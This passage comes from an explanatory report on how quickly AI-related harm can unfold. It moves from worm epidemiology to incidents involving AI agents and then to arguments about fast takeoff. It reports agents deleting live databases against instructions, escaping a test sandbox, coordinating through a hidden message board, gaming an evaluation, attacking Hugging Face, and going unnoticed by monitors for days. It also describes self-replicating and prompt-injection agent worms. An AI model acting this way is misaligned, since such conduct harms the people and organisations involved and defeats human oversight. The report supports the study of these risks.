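This gives 2 minutes 45 seconds for the worm to infect 90 per cent of 75,000 machines. It would have reached only about 130 machines after one minute and a tenth of the total after 1 minute 51 seconds. Going from a tenth to nine tenths would then take just 54 seconds. Anyone watching would therefore see very little for most of the outbreak. With the same b, infecting 90 per cent of ten times as many machines would take only 28 seconds longer.

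In fact Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within about ten minutes, not three. Network congestion explains much of the gap. At the early average rate, 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million messages a second, but the total levelled off at around 55 million a second after about three minutes. Many networks were full, so new copies of the worm had to share capacity with older ones. The gap may also be smaller, because ten minutes is an upper limit. Moore and colleagues could not tell exactly when each machine was infected, but they think most were infected in the first few minutes.

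Many network operators were blocking Slammer's messages within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards and relieved the congestion. But even the earliest blocks came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. To stop a worm from spreading, people have to repair or disconnect machines faster than it infects new ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a paper on the security of AI trading systems, credits Kephart and White with showing that an infection persists only above a threshold set by the rates of contact and cure. At Slammer's measured speed, each infected machine infected another about every 12 seconds, so defenders would have needed to repair or disconnect the average machine within that time.

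Slammer caused disruption at the second level of severity, on a national scale and across borders. It knocked out cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights, and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. It contained no instructions to delete or steal anything. Moore and colleagues thought the effects would probably have been far worse if it had.

### The forecast of fifteen-minute worms

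In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), some of the same researchers, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, had used Code Red to work out how much faster a worm could be. They forecast one that could attack most vulnerable machines "in well under an hour, possibly less than 15 minutes", and called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about fifteen minutes of fame. In their simulation it infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in roughly 15 minutes. Slammer took less time, although it had about a quarter as many machines to infect.

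They also calculated that a worm could infect almost every vulnerable server on the internet in under 30 seconds if its author already had a list of them. This "flash worm" remains hypothetical. The attacker would first have to compile the list, using either a fast scan that took about two hours or a quiet one that took months. The 30 seconds would therefore be the onset time, and the attacker would have done much of the work in the latent period. They argued that people would probably ignore such scans, which were already common.

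A slower worm could be harder to deal with. Staniford and colleagues described one that would spread only along connections people were already making, so its traffic would look normal. They estimated that it could take over more than 10 million machines. Automatic defences that look for sudden bursts of traffic would work better against Slammer than against this worm. But if Slammer had gone silent after ten minutes, people might have needed hours or days just to identify it.

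### What slows harm down

Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry, eventually slowed even Slammer, but variety among systems slows a worm from the start. Slammer sent its messages to random addresses, so if half as many machines had been vulnerable, each copy would have taken twice as long to find one, and the number of infected machines would have taken twice as long to double. Variety also limits the final damage, because machines without the flaw keep working, as most Windows computers did during the CrowdStrike outage.

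A failure also generally spreads more slowly if it needs many people to make the same mistake, and any of them might notice that something is wrong. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that viruses that need a person to do something, such as open an e-mail attachment, tend to spread more slowly than worms, which don't. The delay isn't always long, though, as the run on Silicon Valley Bank showed.

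Physical processes have delays that a faster computer cannot remove. A person who catches influenza usually takes a day or more to fall ill. A container ship needs about two weeks to cross the Pacific, and a manufacturer can take a year or longer to deliver a large power transformer. These delays give people time only when the dangerous thing still has to grow, travel or be built. They gave no protection at Bhopal, where the poison was already in the tank, and they would give none against an AI system that gained control of equipment already in place.

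### AI agents that copy themselves

AI could weaken several of these limits, but the self-copying agents in published tests have so far been much slower than Slammer. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so repairing the flaws those attacks exploit stops them. An AI agent can examine each machine for weaknesses, so differences between machines are less of an obstacle.

AI agents' success rates at copying models onto other machines have risen quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the seven leading models it tested could not yet perform every part of self-replication. Then, in May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities. Agents broke into vulnerable test machines and set up working copies of a model there,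 and a new copy could repeat the process. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best success rate, 81 per cent, though it was copying Qwen, an openly available model, rather than itself. The best rate a year earlier was 6 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The two Qwen models tested copied themselves in 6 to 33 per cent of attempts.

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reported 15 runs of an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 machines. Over seven days, the worm copied itself to an average of 61.8 per cent of them. It also broke into machines through flaws that became public only after its model was trained. But every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm would probably spread more slowly on a real company's network,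 although a more capable model might speed it up.

| Program | Speed of spread | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | Doubled about every 37 minutes | More than 359,000 machines in under a day |
| Slammer, 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds at first | About 75,000 machines, most within minutes |
| Qwen agent, Palisade test, 2026 | About 50 minutes per successful copy | From the US to machines in three other countries |
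| AI worm of Guan and colleagues, 2026 | Roughly steady growth at first, with no fixed doubling time | Half of a 33-machine network in about five days |

If every copy of the Qwen agent made another every 50 minutes and never failed, one agent would become about 75,000 in 13 or 14 hours, but only two or three in the first hour. Part of the delay comes from the size of the model. A model like the smaller Qwen, with 27 billion adjustable numbers, takes up about 54 gigabytes in a common format. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes 72 minutes, while sending Slammer's 404 bytes takes a tiny fraction of a second. Compressed models and faster connections would shorten this, and some copies could share a model. But an agent also has to work out how to attack each machine, and the worm in the 33-machine test needed hundreds of requests to its model for every target. In *AI self-replication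 hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an outside expert told Live Science that self-replication was probably less urgent for now than ransomware and other familiar attacks.

An AI-assisted worm could spread in minutes if the AI's slow work fell in the latent period. For example, an attacker could use AI to find a flaw and then write a small conventional program to exploit it.

AI agents can also infect one another by passing on text instructions that the next agent obeys, which involves much less data than copying a model. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, a system for running personal AI agents that had more than 40,000 active installations. The attack succeeded in 63 per cent of trials and spread through up to five agents in a row, but it weakened as models reworded the text. OpenClaw already had an isolation setting that stopped the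 attack completely, but the researchers found that almost no one used it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes a larger simulation, with up to a million agents, in which a harmful image spread exponentially to almost all of them.

None of these experiments caused harm outside the laboratory. They are good evidence that AI agents can spread on their own, but not that these agents could cause national disruption within an hour.

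### Faster decisions and shared models

AI models usually react more slowly than the trading programs of 2010 or the automatic protection on a power line. They affect how fast a failure spreads mainly because they can take over decisions that people used to make. A company might have one program that detects a problem and another that moves money, with an employee approving each transfer. The delay while the employee decides is slack in Perrow's sense. If an AI agent approves transfers instead, the two programs become more tightly coupled, and a mistake can pass straight from one to the other. Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages, for example when one sells shares and others respond to the lower price.

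When businesses rely on the same few models, one fault can affect many of them at once. Thousands of businesses can use a single model through its supplier, so a faulty update could reach all of them quickly. Even without an update, copies of a model share its weaknesses. A misleading document that fools one copy may well fool the rest, so an attacker doesn't need a different method for every business. Staniford and colleagues expected worm writers to concentrate on widely used software for much the same reason. Using several models would help, but only against some attacks. In the *AgentWorm* trials, some models resisted much better than others, but attacks through shared add-on software succeeded against all of them.

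Still, two businesses with the same model won't necessarily fail together. They give it different instructions, data and permissions, and an agent that drafts letters cannot lose money the way one with access to a bank account can. The danger is greatest when many agents have similar powers and face the same event, such as a sudden fall in share prices. Customers who stay on an older version also give the supplier a chance to catch a bad update before it reaches everyone.

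Central control can also shorten the containment time. If a model runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier may be able to withdraw it from all customers within minutes, without the manual repairs that followed the CrowdStrike update. This would still interrupt every service that depended on the model. A supplier can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. Guan and colleagues built their worm on such a model, so a supplier's controls would not have stopped it.

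AI may reduce the time needed to design a machine or plan an attack, but this mostly shortens the latent period. Physical delays remain once the harmful act has begun, because a disease still has to incubate and a ship still has to cross the ocean.

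## How quickly AI systems have caused harm so far

AI systems have already done harm outside the laboratory, although AI agents have copied themselves between machines only in laboratory tests. In the fastest cases, AI systems wiped out one organisation's data in seconds. The best-documented case took more than four days and involved about 700 agents. Most of these cases are at the first level of severity, loss to one organisation. Much of the evidence comes from companies that built the AI, suffered the damage or sell protection against attacks, so the timings are generally less certain than those from the official inquiries into Chernobyl or Knight Capital.

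### Databases deleted in seconds

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build applications by describing them. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When he asked about restoring the data, the agent replied that this was impossible, but Lemkin recovered all of it. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones.

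Two later deletions came closer to being permanent. In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering, let Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, delete cloud infrastructure that he thought was duplicated. It deleted his live site, about two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a surviving copy and restored it about a day later. In April 2026 Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes software for car-rental firms, said a coding agent had taken nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The latest separate backup was three months old. The hosting provider recovered the newer data within days.

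In these cases, the harm took only as long as the computer needed to carry out a delete command. A person typing the same command would have destroyed the data just as quickly, but might have paused first and noticed that it was the wrong database. When an agent acts alone, no person has that chance to catch the mistake.

The data could be recovered only if there was a copy that the agent could not reach. Grigorev and Crane both lost their ordinary backups and relied on their hosts to find another copy. Either could easily have lost their data permanently within the first minute. The owners are the main source for these accounts, and they have some reason to emphasise the agent's mistake over the permissions they gave it.

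### A package that was public for an hour

An agent's mistake can also affect outsiders. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library where programmers download Python code. Anthropic said the package was available for roughly an hour and that fifteen outside systems ran it.

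That is an average of one system every four minutes. The model published the package once and other people's machines downloaded it, so it did not have to break into each one. CrowdStrike's faulty file also spread from a single source, but it reached millions of computers in not much more time because they already ran the company's software. The model's package reached far fewer because hardly anyone had a reason to download something new and unknown.

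In September 2025, a criminal took over the account of a programmer who maintained several widely used JavaScript packages and published altered versions, which were available for about two hours. The cloud security company Wiz estimated that the altered code reached one in ten cloud environments. The criminal made very little money, partly because other programmers spotted the change quickly. AI played no known part in the attack, but the case suggests that an AI model with access to the right account could reach a large share of the world's software within an hour. The damage would depend on what the code did and how soon someone noticed.

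### Two months of signs before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, with a timeline from April to late July.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It also cut the agents off from the internet, but they could still download software packages from Artifactory, an internal store. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of them. The agents stuck on those tasks were the most likely to look for a way to cheat.

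The latent period had begun during training. On 8 May an agent that could not open the files it needed tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Four days later another agent left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a weakness in Artifactory to get onto the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules.

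On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory. A security alert went off the next day. Responders traced it to the right test and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

This continued for another week, until the agents overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July and it stopped working. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had taken Artifactory over. Staff shut it down, fixed the weakness and brought a clean copy online early on 6 July. OpenAI believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the clean copy went online, agents reached the internet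 again through a different weakness. Later that day they built a new message board.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the first theft from Hugging Face. Its importance is easier to see now than it was then, because it reported hacking in a test where agents were supposed to hack. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, since a complete rebuild of Artifactory delayed the agents by less than two days. Acting in May might have helped more. The model that did most of the damage was trained while the message board and the route to the internet were available, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behaviour.

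### Four and a half days of attack

OpenAI also let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on controlling them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but without its usual safeguards against hacking.

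The agents were mainly trying to cheat on their test. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to calculate the answer to any task. But they assumed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating, and they were looking for clues about this scorer on Hugging Face. OpenAI was not using such a scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had calculated, so the attack did not help them cheat.

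The table combines times from the OpenAI and Wijk reports with the end of Hugging Face's log. All times are in UTC.

| Step | When | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet again | 8 July, 00:06 | – |
| First message on the main message board | 8 July, about 23:00 | 23 hours |
| Agents find and share passwords for Hugging Face accounts | 10 July, 09:41 | 35 hours |
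| A Hugging Face server gives up internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 hours |
| First command run on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 11½ hours |
| Administrator-level access to several groups of servers | Early on 12 July | Under 13 hours |
| Agents copy private source code through the company's internal network | 13 July, 00:50 | About 20 hours or more |
| Last recorded action | 13 July, 14:14 | 13½ hours |

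Some steps took only minutes once an agent knew what to try. At 04:35 on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's server reveal information. The server did so three minutes later, and 26 minutes after that, working passwords for Hugging Face's systems were on the message board. That afternoon, the agents went from preparing a stronger attack to running their first command on a server in 36 minutes.

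If the theft of passwords counts as the first serious harm, the onset time was about three minutes from the upload. If the harm became serious only with administrator-level access, the onset time was closer to a day. As with the ground stop, the onset time also depends on the starting point. The first theft came just over two days after the first entry in Hugging Face's log, at 02:28 on 9 July.

By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords for its cloud accounts and internal messaging, and copied four private collections of source code.

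### Why the whole attack took days

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, is based on 17,613 recorded actions, an average of one every 22 seconds between the first and last entries in the log. On the busiest day, 11 July, the agents took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The log leaves out work that the agents did elsewhere, including on OpenAI's own machines, so their true rate was higher, though probably still far below that of Knight Capital's servers.

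Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reported that most of the actions failed. The agents had to read each result and work out what to try next, whereas Knight's software repeated one operation that worked every time. Communication did not hold the agents up, because they left small programs on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds.

Hundreds of agents could try many approaches at once, but this could not speed up every step. No agent could explore a server until one of them had got into it. The agents also had to wait for people. On 10 July, after finding the account passwords, they asked the owners of private datasets for access, and some owners never replied. Hugging Face's site also turned some agents away as bots. The agents took only 1,135 recorded actions that day, about 15 per cent of the next day's total.

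The number of agents mattered most after a breakthrough. Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack. After one of them showed that files on Hugging Face's server could be read, the share rose to more than 90 per cent during the day. Few teams of human attackers could put hundreds of members to work on a discovery within hours on a Saturday.

Hugging Face drew a similar lesson. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the company points to how many paths agents can test, how quickly they replace failed ones, and how much evidence defenders must then examine. The log supports this claim, which is more modest than saying that a company can be compromised in seconds.

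The agents spent most of the four and a half days searching for methods that worked, so the total doesn't show how long a repeat would take. After one agent found a way to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, others reproduced it. An attacker who already had a complete set of working methods could have repeated the attack much faster, unless Hugging Face had fixed the weaknesses by then. The search would then be part of the latent period, like the scanning needed before a flash worm.

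The agents' aims also affected the timing. They were looking for information about a test, and at least one of the main coordinators seems to have lost interest when they didn't find it. An attacker trying to wreck Hugging Face could have started deleting data as soon as it had administrator-level access, which the agents gained less than a day after the first theft.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked how the incident differed from the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from a laboratory. He was asking about criminal charges, but the two also spread differently. The Morris worm copied itself onto thousands of machines within about a day. OpenAI's models stayed on OpenAI's computers and sent commands from there, so the number of agents depended on how many OpenAI launched.

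That dependence may have limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended their runs unexpectedly, but could not identify it. The attack had therefore lost much of its force more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

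### How long it took people to notice

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security warnings, but gives no exact time of detection. About 58 hours passed between the first theft early on Saturday 11 July and the last recorded action on Monday afternoon, which includes both the detection delay and the time taken to shut the agents out. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious warning reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

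OpenAI took much longer to notice. Its monitoring raised no alert until 12:03 on 19 July, more than eleven days after the agents had got back onto the internet and nearly six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Even that alert was about other agents, which were breaking into OpenAI's own systems, some of them using stolen keys that the earlier agents had left behind.

Much of the damage to OpenAI's systems that day came after the alert. Responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after it. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took control of one of the underlying servers and created a new administrator account. At 17:34, an agent captured the answer to one of its test tasks.

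When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it still did not know that its own agents had attacked the company. It was writing as a worried customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again about some Hugging Face passwords it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, as Willison (2026) describes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. That conversation took place nine days after the first theft.

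Containment took even longer at OpenAI. The company had shut down the tasks using that family of research models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

Outside researchers have checked only part of these events. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine mainly the period from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted. Information about the warnings in May and the response after 19 July therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and they warn that it made mistakes and could have misled them. They had to estimate the times of individual actions. The outline is still fairly reliable, because Hugging Face and OpenAI kept separate records that agree on the main dates.

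Hugging Face's loss was limited. According to the findings Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seem connected to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or the software it distributes. The agents altered one of its private code repositories and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached a working product. If it had, it could have spread to other companies through a shared supplier, which is how a loss to one organisation might become a national disruption.

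### Criminals and spies

OpenAI's agents attacked a real company while trying to pass a test. Spies and criminals choose their targets and know what they want, so one might expect them to work faster than the agents did.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it had detected in mid-September. It believes a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, and that a small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. In one example, Claude spent between one and four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review the result and approve the next step. Removing the human review would not have brought that step below an hour.

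Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It sometimes presented passwords that did not work or described public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Spies also have good reason to work slowly, because a burst of activity is easier to notice and they usually want to stay inside a network for months. Anthropic needed about ten days to work out the extent of the campaign, and banned accounts as it found them. It did not name the victims, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little for anyone else to confirm its claims.

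Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described an intrusion that took roughly ten hours. That is quick for a complete attack, though the figure comes from a company that sells defences. On 13 November 2026, the day of the ground stop, the FBI issued an alert about an attack tool called ARTEX.

Only one reported AI attack did severe damage to a company in well under an hour, and it is the least certain of the reported attacks. David Kennedy, a security consultant and former US National Security Agency hacker, told CNN about the attack, which hit one of his customers. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* reports that more than 30 types of AI agent examined the company's systems at once, logged in with valid usernames and passwords, found a flaw in the second security check, copied a large amount of data and encrypted all of the company's files. Kennedy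 said this took 14 minutes, and that the company noticed nothing for about four and a half hours, until its systems began to fail.

Nobody had independently verified the story when IBTimes UK reported it, and the company remains unnamed. Kennedy was still working on the case when he gave the interview, and early accounts of an attack often change. His industry also benefits when companies worry about attacks.

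Parts of his account are easy to believe, because criminals were already very fast without AI agents. In 2022 the software company Splunk found that one common type of ransomware, which locks up files so that criminals can demand payment, could encrypt nearly 100,000 test files in under six minutes. CrowdStrike reported that in 2024 criminals took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another on the same network, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. Both companies sell security products, but their figures make 14 minutes look possible. His claim that agents found and exploited a new flaw in the login system in the same 14 minutes is more surprising. The attackers may have found the flaw earlier, and they must already have had the usernames and passwords, so the 14 minutes probably leave out a latent period.

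If Kennedy is right, detecting the attack took about 19 times as long as carrying it out. By then the data theft could not be undone, because a company can restore encrypted files from a backup but cannot ensure that thieves delete their copies.

### What AI has done at each level of severity

AI systems have clearly caused losses to individual organisations within an hour. Coding agents have deleted databases in seconds, and Hugging Face began to lose passwords three minutes after an agent uploaded a dataset. The databases' owners eventually recovered most or all of their data, so the best-supported cases were serious but not ruinous. Kennedy's customer may have suffered a worse loss in less time.

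No known AI failure has caused disruption on a national scale within an hour. Fifteen machines ran the package from Claude Mythos 5, far fewer than the Slammer worm infected or the CrowdStrike outage disabled.

AI has arguably contributed to harm at this level much more slowly. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a program trained on past cases to select childcare benefit claims for officials to check. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, pushing many into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The program was only one cause, because officials made the accusations and the law allowed very harsh penalties. The harm built up over years, without any sudden failure that would have set off an alarm.

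AI has also killed individuals quickly. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software did not correctly identify her or predict her path, and the safety driver was not watching the road. A single death does not fit well into any of the four levels, because it is far more serious than a lost database but much less serious than mass death.

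No publicly known AI failure has caused mass death at any speed. Armed forces have used AI to help choose targets in wars that killed thousands of people, but in the known cases commanders decided to use it and people approved the strikes. Those deaths raise serious questions about AI, but they differ from deaths caused by a system failing or acting against its owner's wishes.

No one has permanently lost control of an AI system in a way that threatened humanity. OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for more than eleven days without realising it. But the models were running on OpenAI's own computers, and staff could still switch them off once they understood what was happening.

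## Arguments that an AI catastrophe would be sudden or gradual

No AI failure so far has disrupted a country within an hour, let alone killed thousands of people. People who expect a sudden catastrophe therefore rely mostly on arguments about systems more capable than today's. Like those who expect a gradual catastrophe, they are mostly discussing the fourth level of severity (extinction or permanent loss of human control), though much of what they claim would also apply to mass death.

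### Five premises

The case for suddenness is scattered over several books and essays, but it comes down to five premises:

1. AI acts far faster than people do.
2. Its abilities could grow quickly, or it could prepare without anyone noticing.
3. Many copies of it could act together.
4. Some actions do vast harm quickly.
5. People could not respond before the point of no return.

If all five are true, a catastrophe could become irreversible within hours of the first harmful act.

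The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). The title refers to an AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, and Bostrom asked how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to that level. A slow takeoff would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one "some short temporal interval, such as minutes, hours, or days". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already argued in 2008 that an AI improving itself could become superintelligent within weeks. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent AI without it killing everyone.

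AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) makes a more general version of the argument ("x-risk" means existential risk). People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, so faster events leave them with less control, and eventually perhaps with none. Katja Grace and her co-authors compare this to driving, where even perfect brakes won't help a driver who has no time to react.

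AI Impacts distinguishes four kinds of speed: how fast AI systems act, how fast new ones appear, how fast AI produces other technologies such as weapons, and how fast society changes as a result. Only the first bears directly on whether harm could happen within an hour. The other three mostly affect how well prepared people are. AI Impacts also lists objections, including that AI would speed up the detection of dangers as well as the dangers.

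Someone who gave each of the argument's five premises an independent 80 per cent chance of being true would give all five together about a 33 per cent chance. But the premises are connected, because an AI clever enough to hide its preparations would probably also be good at finding quick ways to do harm. Even if one premise is false, a person could still use a less capable AI to cause a sudden disaster.

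Premises 1 to 3 are about AI itself. Premise 4 depends on the physics and biology of particular harms, and premise 5 depends on how well people can watch AI systems and stop them.

### How much faster AI acts

Computer circuits switch millions of times faster than nerve cells fire. Yudkowsky calculated in 2008 that a mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. No current AI comes near this speed. A language model performs a huge number of calculations for each word, so it writes tens or perhaps hundreds of words a second.

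How much faster thinking helps depends on the rest of the job. Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a job and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose an attack would take people 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 waiting for deliveries, replies and test results. An AI that thought 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in just over two hours, but the attack would still take about ten days. Even an AI that thought infinitely fast could carry out the attack only ten times faster than people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also lost time waiting for people to answer.

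Premise 1 is therefore most convincing for attacks that the attacker already knows how to carry out using only commands to computers. It is much less convincing when the attacker has to discover something or move physical objects.

### How quickly AI's abilities could grow

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine smarter than people could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom expressed the idea as a formula:

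growth in intelligence per unit of time = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. Once AI does most of this work itself, optimisation power rises with intelligence, so the outcome depends on what happens to the difficulty:

- If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows in a straight line.
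- If the difficulty stays the same, intelligence doubles at regular intervals.
- If the difficulty falls in proportion as intelligence rises, each doubling takes less time than the last, and on paper intelligence becomes infinite by a fixed date.

The formula doesn't show which case is real, and intelligence has no agreed unit. Bostrom thought the difficulty might be low around human level, partly because developers might have computing power and text that their AI had not yet used. A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of this part of his book, was unconvinced, arguing that developers had probably used up both reserves already and that each could give only a single boost.

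The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, objected mainly to the idea that one project could leave the rest of the world behind. In his view, technologies improve through many small innovations, which companies sell to and copy from one another, so a single team is unlikely to pull far ahead within days. Farming and then industry had sped up economic growth, and he speculated that the next such change could have the world economy doubling every few weeks. But he expected the speed-up to be spread across many competitors, who could keep one another in check.

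Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at AI research, someone will probably build one that is decent at it, and people will be using that one widely. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, world output takes about 23 years to double. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any past growth in world output, but people would see it coming.

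*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, calls it absurd to expect AI to go from clearly below human ability to far above it in hours or days, and argues that scientific and engineering projects don't work on timescales that short. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* finds no good reason to think that superhuman ability must take any particular minimum time to reach, and considers it plausible that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks. This leaves the possibility open but doesn't show that it is likely.

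MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a pace between these extremes, with a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total intellectual work AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. They argue that progress should accelerate sharply once AI does a large share of research. Mathematics and computer science would speed up much more than drug development, which needs slow trials.

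They also consider how this would affect human decisions. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. This is a good reason to expect worse decisions, but not to expect a catastrophe within an hour, because at that speed ten weeks of warning would still be one week.

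Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, though people still do a lot of the work. Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

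AI agents did less well in an independent test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. These findings fit an acceleration over months or years but don't point to a jump within hours. Developers also still need weeks or months to train a leading model.

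### Six conditions for a fast takeoff

A dangerous AI would also need more than greater intelligence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) divides the route to a fast catastrophe into six conditions. It defines "fast" broadly, as anything from minutes to a couple of weeks.

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe.
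3. If it doesn't, it can learn the rest quickly.
4. It can quickly gain control of whatever it needs to act on that knowledge.
5. This knowledge and control are enough to make it capable of catastrophe.
6. It uses that capability quickly.

The third condition matters only if the second is false. Since the superintelligent AI exists from the start, Luuk's "fast takeoff" is mostly about how soon the AI could do harm, and much less about how it became so intelligent.

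Luuk thinks the third condition usually fails when the AI needs a new physical technology. Intelligence helps a researcher choose which idea to test, but the test still takes time. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. A superintelligent AI might have made the prediction in a second, but it would still have needed someone to build the particle collider.

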